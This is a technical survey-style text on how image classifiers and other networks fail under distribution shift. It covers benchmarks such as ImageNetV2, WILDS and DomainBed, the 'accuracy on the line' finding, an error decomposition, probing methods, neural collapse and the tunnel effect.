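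| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked the image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequency in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by 14 points, about the difference between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks newer than AlexNet. A detail of how people filter the images can therefore cause a large shift gap. It is less clear what made the ImageNetV2 images hard. The original test set had an average selection frequency of 71%, so by that measure the new one was no harder. Recht and colleagues had also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and people did about as well on the new images as on the old ones.

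### ImageNet-C: artificial corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the opposite approach and used a program to add noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to the ordinary ImageNet test photographs. The resulting test set, ImageNet-C, has 75 variants. Every corrupted image has a clean original, so the experimenter knows exactly what changed. D'Amour and colleagues took their pixelated images from this set. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative robustness, which adjusts for a classifier's accuracy on clean images, had hardly changed between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNets.

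This control makes the test less realistic. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the criticism that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications, because the tested model has no prior information about a corruption even after processing many images with it. In practice, a vision system on a foggy road could adapt to the fog. The test can also overestimate robustness, since a model that copes with corruptions may still fail on photographs from another source.

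### WILDS and worst-group accuracy

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected ten datasets from real applications and recorded which environment each example came from. In some, the test environments are absent from training. For example, one dataset has 203,029 wildlife photographs from 323 automatic cameras, and the test photographs come from cameras not used in training. In others, every test environment also occurs in training, but in a different proportion, and the score is the accuracy in the environment where the model does worst. A satellite dataset combines the two designs. Models are trained on older images from all parts of the world and tested on newer ones, with accuracy measured separately for each region. In an example from 2020, a model identified land use correctly in 55.3% of test images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa.

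Part of that difference may arise because the African images are harder for any model, rather than because of the shift. To find out, one would have to train a model on plenty of African images and see how well it does. Koh and colleagues also included only datasets on which the shift substantially reduced performance, and left out others, such as object recognition for self-driving cars in different locations, where it did not. WILDS therefore shows that large gaps occur in real applications, but not how often a new environment causes one.

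Researchers can define groups more finely than by environment. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group $g = (a, y)$ as a combination of an attribute $a$, such as the background of a picture, and a label $y$. Worst-group accuracy is then

$$\min_{g}\; \Pr\,[f(x) = y \mid g].$$

On the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, the colour rule has higher average accuracy than the shape rule, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it misclassifies every green image labelled 1. The shape rule is right about 75% of the time in every group, so it has the higher worst-group accuracy on the same images. *AGRO* (2022) reports that a method that searches for groups on which a model makes many errors raised worst-group accuracy by 25.5% on average over ordinary training, with no loss of overall accuracy.

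The measure needs enough examples from the rarest group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes experiments in which most datasets had only two examples in each minority group. With so few examples, group accuracy on the validation data, the examples held back for choosing between models, greatly overestimated the final test result. For example, a hypothetical model that is right on 30% of a minority group has a 9% chance of getting both of two examples right, so about four or five out of 50 such models would be expected to get a perfect score.

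These tests are still in use. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) lists WILDS among the foundations of the field and credits it with showing that even methods that excel on artificial shifts have gaps on natural ones.

### Accuracy on the line

ImageNetV2 lowered every model's accuracy but barely changed their ranking. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) examined how general this pattern is, using more than 3,000 models ranging from logistic regression to large neural networks. It plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line, with $R^2 = 0.996$ for ImageNetV2, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog and 0.984 for the satellite images in WILDS. On CIFAR-10, training a model for longer, on more data of the same kind or with different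 settings moved it along the line but not off it.

The fit is best if one first converts each accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Two classes have the labels $y = \pm 1$, and the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier $\text{sign}(\theta \cdot x)$, with $\theta$ of length 1, then has the accuracy $\Phi(\theta \cdot \mu / \sigma)$. The shift changes the mean to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation to $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these gives

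$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_p) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta \cdot \Delta.$$

In a space with $d$ dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, and $\theta \cdot \Delta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. When $d$ is large, the last term nearly vanishes, and all classifiers fall on one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. If $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, an accuracy of 84.1% falls to 75.8%, and an accuracy of 97.7% falls to 91.9%.

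The derivation assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the classifier learned. Shortcuts violate this assumption. When the colours in Colored MNIST reverse, the shift points against the feature the classifier uses, so $\theta \cdot \Delta$ is large and negative for the models that rely on colour most. Many researchers therefore read the line as evidence that harmful shortcuts are uncommon in practice.

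Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, ordinary scores did not predict performance on corrupted images. This is consistent with the linear trend, because the copies' ordinary scores varied by only about 0.1 points and the trend describes models that differ far more than that.

### Shifts that break the line

Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. In Camelyon17, a part of WILDS, a model decides whether an image of tissue contains a tumour, and the test images come from a new hospital. Models with an in-distribution accuracy of 95% scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The variation persisted after averaging each model over ten training runs. (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, break down the errors on these images by cause.)

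Another exception was CIFAR-10 with random noise added to the pixels, where $R^2$ was only 0.44. Under the simple model, this may be because the shift doesn't scale everything by a common factor $\gamma$. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, while this noise adds the same variance in all of them. When Miller and colleagues used noise with the same covariance as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

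In both cases in-distribution accuracy merely predicted little, but it can also be misleading. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) found real data on which models that do better in-distribution do worse after the shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data together with nuisance features can be enough to cause this. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) found a related reversal when people reuse a network for new classes, where the more accurate of two published versions can be the worse choice.

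### Reversals hidden in pooled test sets

Even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy closely follow a linear trend, the trend can be reversed on a large subset of the out-of-distribution data. Suppose model A has an in-distribution accuracy of 80% and model B 90%. On three quarters of the out-of-distribution images, A scores 70% and B 68%, and on the remaining quarter, A scores 60% and B 90%. Over all the out-of-distribution images, A scores 67.5% and B 73.5%, so B looks better out-of-distribution too, although it is less accurate than A on the subset that contains most of the images.

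Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets in standard benchmarks. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which out-of-distribution examples each one got right. They then used a gradient-based search to choose examples on which accuracy correlated as negatively as possible with in-distribution accuracy. For chest X-rays, where models were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images. On PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, the largest subset with a clear reversal contained only 250 of 3,929 sketches.

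A search for negative correlations might find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues computed the final correlations on models not used in the search. The reversal was weaker but still present when these models came from different architecture families. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the most frequently misclassified images, so the chosen images are not simply the hard ones.

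But a correlation of −0.60 describes how consistently accuracy falls from model to model, not how far, so the loss for the patients in the subset could be small. It is also unclear what the chosen images have in common. One category of disorders of the lung lining was somewhat more common among the chosen X-rays (68% against 61%), and the descriptions a language model generated for other datasets were inconsistent. In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of pooling, but in the published version they wrote only that it "can be" one.

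In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen et al. argue that a dataset with accuracy on the line is unsuitable for testing reliance on shortcuts, because its shift does not make them harmful. They found that most leading datasets have this defect. One could object that a correlation is not spurious if it still helps on average in new environments. Salaudeen et al. answer that a model can use a link between occupation and gender, do well on average wherever that link holds, and still fail the people who don't fit it. The disagreement is partly about whether average accuracy is the right goal, which more measurements won't settle.

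### DomainBed: specialized methods against ordinary training

By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty methods for learning from several environments to do well in a new one. Many of these methods train the representation to look the same in every environment. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared eight such methods with ordinary training under equal conditions. Using their test suite, DomainBed, they held out each environment of seven image datasets in turn and tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method. They ran the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

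Ordinary training averaged 67.0% in the held-out environments, and the specialized methods ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%. On PACS, ordinary training reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best published result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning made the difference. If so, earlier papers had compared their methods with a weak baseline. They do not claim that better methods are impossible.

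More recent methods do somewhat better on PACS. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% for ordinary training and between 81.1% and 87.3% for the specialized methods. The highest-scoring method's lead comes from paintings, cartoons and photographs; on sketches it scores 76.7%, against 77.1% for ordinary training. The 2020 and 2026 figures for ordinary training differ by 1.9 points, about as much as many of the improvements.

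DomainBed is now also used as a task for AI research agents. *FML-bench* (2026) prompts an agent to beat ordinary training on Colored MNIST in unseen environments "while maintaining in-domain accuracy". These goals conflict when the test environment is the one with reversed colours, because a model that relies on shape instead of colour has lower in-distribution accuracy.

### Choosing a model without test data

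Training a network involves many settings, such as the learning rate, the training time and the strength of any special penalty. Developers usually try several combinations and keep the one that does best on validation data. Under distribution shift they have no validation data from the test distribution, and if they did, they could simply train on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose. Their results for Colored MNIST include invariant risk minimization, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues had introduced with this dataset:

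| Validation data | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

These are averages over the three possible test environments, which is why ordinary training does better here than in Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment. When the 80% or the 90% environment is held out, colour gives the right label in only 50% or 45% of the pooled training images, so a network has to learn shape. A model that used shape in these two cases and colour when the 10% environment is held out would average (75 + 75 + 10)/3 ≈ 53%.

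Invariant risk minimization has a clear advantage when models are chosen using validation images from the test environment, but none when they are chosen using held-back training images. The search may well have produced a network that used shape, but on images from the 80% and 90% environments it would have scored about ten points lower than one that used colour. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) likewise attributes methods' worse results under DomainBed's rules to the shortcut in the validation set, which misleads model selection. Teney and colleagues point out that studies that choose models by in-distribution accuracy will miss the best ones whenever that accuracy is inversely related to out-of-distribution accuracy.

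Leaving out a training environment doesn't help in this case either, because colour predicts the label in both the 80% and the 90% environment. The procedure assumes that the test environment is a typical draw from the same population as the training environments, and nobody can check this with only two or three training environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore treat choosing the settings as a learning problem, which needs an assumption about how test data relate to training data. They conclude that a training method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Choosing settings with test images raised the average accuracy of ordinary training over all seven datasets by only about two points, so a better rule would not have closed the gap on most of these datasets.

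### Larger models and broader pretraining

Better models tend to have smaller gaps. Of the models Recht and colleagues list, the weakest lost 12.5 percentage points of accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and the best lost 2.9. But the better models are only further along the line relating accuracy on the two test sets, and anything that raises in-distribution accuracy can move a model along it. Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large and varied dataset, might also lift models above the line.

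Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images improved on both test sets but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On photographs from wildlife cameras, pretrained networks followed a different line. They conjecture that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with unfamiliar camera angles, which don't arise in satellite images because these are always taken from directly above.

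They also applied ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 without training them on it. Nothing in the networks' training favours the original test images over the new ones, so any remaining difference should reflect how hard the images are for them. The gap narrowed but did not close, so part of the original gap came from training on CIFAR-10 and part from new images that are harder for current networks.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) concludes that the standard multi-environment benchmarks no longer challenge models pretrained on web data, such as CLIP, possibly because that data contained the test images. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested such models on the subsets where the relation had reversed, the correlations were positive again, between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness, because the models had not trained specifically on either set of images. Both sets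 may have been out-of-distribution for the models, or, since many of the datasets are public, both may have been in the pretraining data. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen objects to the common assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

There is some evidence that pretraining also weakens shortcuts. *AGRO* reports that ordinary training on top of a strong pretrained image model gave competitive worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with altered backgrounds, whereas a weaker pretrained model left a large gap. This result doesn't show whether the stronger model had a better representation or had seen more birds in unusual places during pretraining.

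The distinction may not matter to a hospital that only wants correct diagnoses, as long as the training data cover its patients. It matters more when the data can't provide that coverage. In *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, Majumdar (2025) writes that machine learning has made remarkable progress where training conditions represent test conditions, but that covering all the relevant variation is difficult in fields such as robotics, healthcare and cybersecurity. To measure how much of a gain comes from coverage, researchers have to control the pretraining data, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for CLIP.

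## The claim that representations are too tied to the training data

The hypothesis that a model fails after a shift because its representation fits the training data too closely can mean at least three things. Suppose a network learned to recognize tumours in tissue images from a few hospitals and fails on images from a new one. In *information loss*, the representation of a new image no longer contains enough information to tell tumours from healthy tissue. In *misalignment*, the representation still separates tumours from healthy tissue, but it arranges new images differently from training images, so no single final layer works for both sets of images. In *misreading*, a single final layer would work for both sets, but training found one that doesn't.

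Suppose the representation is a single number, which is 1 for training images of tumours and −1 for training images of healthy tissue. Under information loss, it might be 0 for every image from the new hospital. Under misalignment, it might be 3 for new tumours and 1 for new healthy tissue. A cut-off at 2 would separate the new images, but no single cut-off works at every hospital, because training tumours and new healthy tissue are both at 1. Misreading requires a second number. Suppose the first is 1 for tumours and −1 for healthy tissue at every hospital, while the second follows the label only at the training hospitals. A final layer that relies on the second number then fails at the new hospital, although the first would have worked.

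Fixing information loss requires a different representation, but a new final layer is enough to fix misreading. In the misaligned example, subtracting 2 from the number for each new image would be enough.

Whether a failure counts as misalignment or misreading depends on what else the representation contains. If the representation in the misaligned example also had a second number, 0 for the training hospitals and 1 for the new one, then the first number minus twice the second would be 1 for every tumour and −1 for all healthy tissue. A shared final layer would therefore exist, but the model couldn't learn the weight of −2 from the training data, because the second number is always 0 there.

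### Splitting the test error into four parts

Galstyan and colleagues turned these distinctions into measurements. Keep the learned representation $h$ fixed and put any final layer $V$ on top of it. Let $E_{\text{train}}(V)$ be the resulting error rate averaged over the training environments, $E_{\text{test}}(V)$ the same for the test environments, and $E_{\text{all}}(V)$ the average over all of them. If $W$ is the final layer that training produced, the four errors are

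$$e_0' = E_{\text{train}}(W), \qquad e_1' = \min_V E_{\text{test}}(V),$$

$$e_2' = E_{\text{test}}(\tilde W) \ \text{ with } \ \tilde W = \arg\min_V E_{\text{all}}(V), \qquad e_3' = E_{\text{test}}(W).$$

$e_0'$ is the error in the training environments, $e_1'$ is the lowest test error that any final layer could reach with this representation, $e_2'$ is the test error of the final layer that is best for all environments together, and $e_3'$ is the ordinary test error. The ordinary test error is the sum of four contributions, which are $e_0'$ and the three differences between successive errors. The last column shows an invented example in which the four errors are 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.30.

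| Contribution | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training set underfitting | $e_0 = e_0'$ | 0.02 |
| Test set inseparability | $e_1 = e_1' - e_0'$ | 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04 |
| Training-test misalignment | $e_2 = e_2' - e_1'$ | 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04 |
| Classifier non-invariance | $e_3 = e_3' - e_2'$ | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |

Inseparability measures the error caused by information lost in the representation, and classifier non-invariance measures the error caused by how the final layer uses the information that remains. In the example, the second kind accounts for two thirds of the test error, and a better final layer on the same representation could lower the error from 0.30 to 0.10.

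Some contributions can be negative. If the test hospital's images are easier than the training images, $e_1'$ can be smaller than $e_0'$. This can also happen because a final layer for one test hospital has only that hospital to fit, while $W$ has to suit several. Galstyan and colleagues prove that each contribution is at least zero on average over random choices of training environments. Their proof assumes that there are as many training as test environments, that training finds the lowest possible error, and that the labels have the same proportions in every environment. The method can't predict a failure, only explain it afterwards, because $e_1'$ and $e_2'$ require labelled test data.

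### Coloured digits and tissue images

In 2021 Galstyan and colleagues applied the breakdown to their own version of Colored MNIST. In each environment, every digit had its own randomly chosen colour, coded as a list of 50 numbers, so colours learned in training were no help elsewhere. They trained networks on three environments, using both ordinary training and methods designed for such shifts. In a new environment the error was usually above 0.8, yet inseparability was close to zero, meaning that a final layer trained on the new environment could tell the digits apart. The layer trained on the old environments could not, and often neither could a layer trained on old and new environments together. Only one method avoided this failure. It penalized information about the environment in the representation, and at the right strength it reduced the test error to 0.09.

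This result shows that the classes remained separable, but it does not rule out the loss of the core feature, shape. Colour identifies the digit within each environment, including the new one, so a final layer trained there could succeed by using the new colours even if the representation had lost the digits' shapes.

The total error can also hide large changes in its causes. In one training run, it stayed above 0.7 throughout, but it came mainly from underfitting at first and later from a mixture of the other three contributions.

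The results were different on Camelyon17, the tissue images from five hospitals. Inseparability contributed most among the models that performed well, as one would expect from information loss, but its size varied a lot between random seeds and during training. At the test hospital, classifier non-invariance contributed most in the first passes through the data, and separability deteriorated later. The same network could therefore be a case of misreading early in training and of information loss at the end.

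Galstyan and colleagues then tried a representation that training on tissue images could not damage. They took a ResNet-50 that had learned from ImageNet photographs by self-supervision, that is, without labels, froze it and trained only the final layer on Camelyon17. These were the error rates with ordinary training:

| Network | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, trained from scratch | 0.164 | 0.287 |
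| ResNet-50, pretrained and frozen | 0.138 | 0.077 |

The improvement at the test hospital is large, but freezing is not the only difference between the two networks. They also have different architectures, and one was pretrained on a huge collection of varied photographs with a different objective. Any of these differences could have produced the better representation. A cleaner test would compare two copies of the same pretrained ResNet-50, one frozen and the other fully trained. The improvement at the validation hospital is much smaller, so the result depends heavily on which hospital is new.

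The frozen network's 21-point advantage is unlikely to be due to a lucky random seed. When Koh and colleagues trained the DenseNet-121 ten times, its accuracy at the test hospital averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. But pretraining is not necessary for good results there, since some of the networks that Miller and colleagues trained from scratch reached about 95%.

When Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the low accuracy there isn't simply due to hard images. The gap also persists with newer software. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that the same architecture, trained from scratch, reached 96.6% accuracy on new images from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two hospitals.

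Pathology researchers now mostly use large networks pretrained on tissue images, often with their weights frozen. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten such networks it examined strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. Its robustness index measures how far biology, rather than the medical centre, determines which images lie close together in the representation. A score above 1 means that biology outweighs the centre, and only one network exceeded this, slightly. When classifiers built on these representations got a cancer type wrong, the cause was typically images of other cancer types from the same centre. *HERO* (2026) notes that the representations of current networks still cluster by medical centre and that their predictions change with the scanner and the stain.

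A representation can encode both the hospital and the diagnosis, so it does not necessarily lose information by encoding the hospital. In the experiments on Camelyon17, separability at new hospitals was more stable while the hospitals were still easy to tell apart. The harm arises when a classifier uses the hospital to predict the diagnosis, or when images from one hospital lie so close together in the representation that the classifier confuses their diagnoses.

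### What would refute each claim

Each claim predicts that a particular repair will fail or succeed, so each can be wrong about a given network and a given shift:

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Information loss | With the representation frozen, a final layer trained on labelled test-distribution examples does about as well as a whole network trained on them |
| Misalignment | One final layer does well on both training and test data |
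| Misreading | Even the best shared final layer does hardly better on test data than the original one |

The comparison with a whole network is needed to tell whether classes are inseparable because the representation is poor or because the images are blurry. Whether a representation seems too tied to the training data may also depend on the type of shift. Chou and colleagues found that networks with more compressed representations did worse when reused for new classes, but this pattern did not hold for corrupted images of the old classes.

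Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, ran the test for information loss on image datasets from DomainBed. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the training environments, froze its representation, and trained a new final layer on examples from all environments, including the test environment. They then measured accuracy on other examples from the test environment. The accuracy was usually about as high as when they trained the whole network on all environments, though the gap was around five percentage points in a few cases. Without the fine-tuning, the procedure did not reliably give good results, so the size of the representation alone does not explain the success. Because the new final layer had to work for both the training and test environments, the result is also evidence against misalignment.

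Rosenfeld and colleagues started from a pretrained network, while the networks with high inseparability on Camelyon17 had learned only from tissue images, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) objects that ordinary training sometimes learns useful features poorly, and that later training for robustness can do little to recover them. Each position could be true of some networks.

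Clean evidence for misalignment is harder to find. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, studied Pi0, a pretrained model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They taught it sets of tasks, one task at a time, mixing in examples of earlier tasks so that it would not forget them. In familiar scenes, its success rate on earlier tasks hardly changed as it learned new ones. But in scenes that differed in lighting, camera angle or some other way, its success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 16 to 48 percentage points over the same training, depending on the set of tasks.

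Ruiz and colleagues then used linear probes to predict the positions of the robot's gripper and of the object it was handling. They trained one probe on familiar scenes and tested it on both familiar and altered scenes. They trained and tested a second probe on altered scenes. The first probe's result on altered scenes was the worst of the three in 96.6% of comparisons for the gripper and 92.9% for the object. Its median $R^2$ for the object on those scenes was negative, meaning it did worse than always guessing the average position. The second probe recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy in most cases.

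Ruiz and colleagues conclude that most of the information is still there but misaligned. Their results count against a wholesale loss of information, but they fit misreading as well as they fit misalignment. In the terms of Galstyan and colleagues, the probe trained on altered scenes corresponds to $e_1'$ and the transferred probe to $e_3'$. Distinguishing misalignment from misreading also requires $e_2'$, which comes from a probe trained on both kinds of scene together. The study covers only one model and one random seed.

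*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models, using probes that predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. The probes worked when trained and tested on the same kind of question but often failed on another kind, especially when the answers were long. Here too, the information was still present, but its relation to the activations had changed.

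A fall in probe accuracy is not always the representation's fault. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to estimate an overall effect from the results of several studies. To weight the studies correctly, a network has to infer how much their true effects vary. Garg probed for the total weight the studies deserve. After a shift to data dominated by sampling noise, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which looks like information loss. But the best possible prediction from the full input, the ceiling, had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47. The floor, which is what the reported sampling errors alone predict, had risen from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of the available range that the probe recovered was

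$$\frac{0.64 - 0.01}{0.82 - 0.01} \approx 0.78 \ \text{ before the shift and } \ \frac{0.40 - 0.09}{0.47 - 0.09} \approx 0.82 \ \text{ after it.}$$

The new data contained less information, and the representation captured about the same share of it as before. Yet the networks' prediction error went from within 3% of the best achievable before the shift to more than twice the best achievable after it. A poorer representation of the studies' weights does not seem to explain this, so at least part of the problem probably lies elsewhere in the network.

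### What a probe can read and what the network uses

A final layer trained on test data is a linear probe, so its success shows that someone with labels from the test distribution could extract useful information from the representation, but not that the network was using that information.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to predict whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentence pairs. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. Yet probes on the networks' representations could classify new sentences as past or present with about 80% accuracy, almost the same as for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors, it fell to just over 60%, still above the 50% expected by chance.

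In an artificial version of the task, Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. The letter had nothing to do with the right answer, but probes detected it well above chance. The probes were less accurate in smaller networks, which suggests that a large representation retains many features the network does not use. A core feature that probes can still detect after a shift could also be unused.

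A probe can also succeed by reading something other than its target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe that identifies the grammatical category of words with 85% accuracy. The representation may encode only which word it is, and the probe can infer the category from that. Similarly, a probe for the digit in the coloured digits could succeed by reading the colour.

Linear probes can also miss information that is present, as some did with the Othello board, but this matters less for the error breakdown. Galstyan and colleagues deliberately use the same kind of classifier as the network's final layer, because information that no such layer can extract can't help the network's predictions. High inseparability therefore means that the final layer can't extract the information, though the representation may still contain it.

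To find out what information a network uses, researchers have to change the representation and watch the output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does this by removing information about a property. It trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the directions in the representation the classifier relies on, and repeats this until linear classifiers can no longer predict the property. If the network's answers get worse, it was probably using the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) explains that the drop in performance has to be larger than after removing the same amount of random information, since any deletion may do some damage. The paper also tests newer methods that are meant to remove less other information.

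For the tissue images, one could remove information about the hospital from the representation and see whether the errors at the new hospital change. If they fall, the final layer was wrongly using that information as a sign of disease. If they stay the same, the final layer was probably not relying on it in any linear form, even if a probe could easily detect it.

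## Evidence that later layers discard information needed elsewhere

Each layer of a network can lose information about the input. Some loss is useful, since the colour of the sofa is irrelevant to telling cats from dogs. But several research groups have found signs that the last layers also remove distinctions that don't matter for the training labels but do matter for other data. If so, this loss explains some failures under distribution shift, and in those cases an earlier layer should give better results than the last one.

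### Neural collapse

Training usually continues after a classifier gets every training image right, because the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens to the representation in this last phase. They trained 480 networks, using three architectures and seven image datasets, and found a common pattern, which they named neural collapse. The representations of each class's training images become nearly identical, converging to the class mean. The class means spread out as evenly as possible. Each class's weights in the final layer come to point in the same direction as its mean, and the network ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

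In symbols, let $\mu_c$ be the mean representation of class $c$ and $\mu_G$ the mean of all training images. The within-class covariance

$$\Sigma_W = \text{average of } (h - \mu_c)(h - \mu_c)^\top$$

goes to zero, and the vectors $\mu_c - \mu_G$ become equally long. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$. Two classes therefore lie in opposite directions, three lie 120° apart, and ten lie about 96° apart.

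This arrangement suits the training task because the angles between the class means are as large as they can be for all pairs at once, so only a large disturbance can push an image from one class into another. Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on test images and resistance to deliberately misleading changes in the input improved as collapse progressed. But longer training could have produced both the collapse and the improvements, without one causing the other. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes several settings in which stronger collapse on the training data went with worse results on new in-distribution images and on other tasks. Opinion is still favourable on the whole. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes neural collapse as often beneficial, and distinguishes it from model collapse, the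 decline of generative models that learn from their own output.

If a network trained to label photographs as "vehicle" or "animal" collapsed completely, every vehicle would have the same representation, so no final layer could separate trucks from buses for a new task. However, collapse describes the training images, and the representations of other images may still differ from one another. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* reports that even ordinary test images did not collapse in a network trained on CIFAR-10. The effect of later layers on other data therefore has to be measured separately.

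### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe on every layer of a network. They looked for the first layer at which the probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy on the task it was trained on. Some of the networks learned CIFAR-10 and others CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 different classes.

| Network | Training data | First layer to reach 95% of final accuracy |
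|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 |

Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers up to this point the *extractor* and the remaining ones the *tunnel*. In the tunnel, the probe's accuracy hardly rises, but the representation keeps changing. In VGG-19 and the fully connected network, its numerical rank, roughly the number of directions in which it varies noticeably, falls to about the number of classes. In VGG-19, the representations of images in the same class also move closer together while the classes move apart, much as in neural collapse.

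To see how this affects other data, they froze networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained probes to recognize ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases accuracy was highest in the middle of the network, at the last layer before the tunnel, and then fell, closely following the rank.

The tunnel forms early in training. In VGG-19 the rank of the deeper layers fell within the first 75 steps, long before the phase in which Papyan and colleagues observed neural collapse, so stopping early would probably not prevent it. Spare depth seems to matter more than training time. When Masarczyk and colleagues made a fully connected network deeper, the extractor stayed the same length and all the additional layers became part of the tunnel. Networks that had learned fewer classes also had longer tunnels, and their accuracy on other data started to fall at an earlier layer.

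### When the tunnel is strong, weak or absent

Masarczyk and colleagues used only small images, 32 pixels wide, and at most 100 classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the effect also occurs under other conditions. They trained 64 networks, most of them on a part of ImageNet with 100 classes, and varied the image size, the architecture and other settings. For each network they trained probes on eight other datasets. If $a_{\text{best}}$ is the highest accuracy that a probe reaches at any layer and $a_{\text{last}}$ is its accuracy at the last layer before the output, the share of performance retained is

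$$r = 100 \times \frac{a_{\text{last}}}{a_{\text{best}}}.$$

A network whose best layer allows 60% accuracy and whose last layer allows 45% has $r = 75$. By this measure, 39 of the 64 networks had a strong tunnel ($r$ below 80), 13 a medium one, 8 a weak one and 4 practically none. These counts depend on which networks Harun and colleagues chose to train, so they are no guide to how common tunnels are in practice. The comparisons between matched networks are more informative:

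| Change to the network or its training | $r$ before | $r$ after |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping the training images at random | 64 | 78 |
| Removing two early steps that shrink the image | 65 | 84 |
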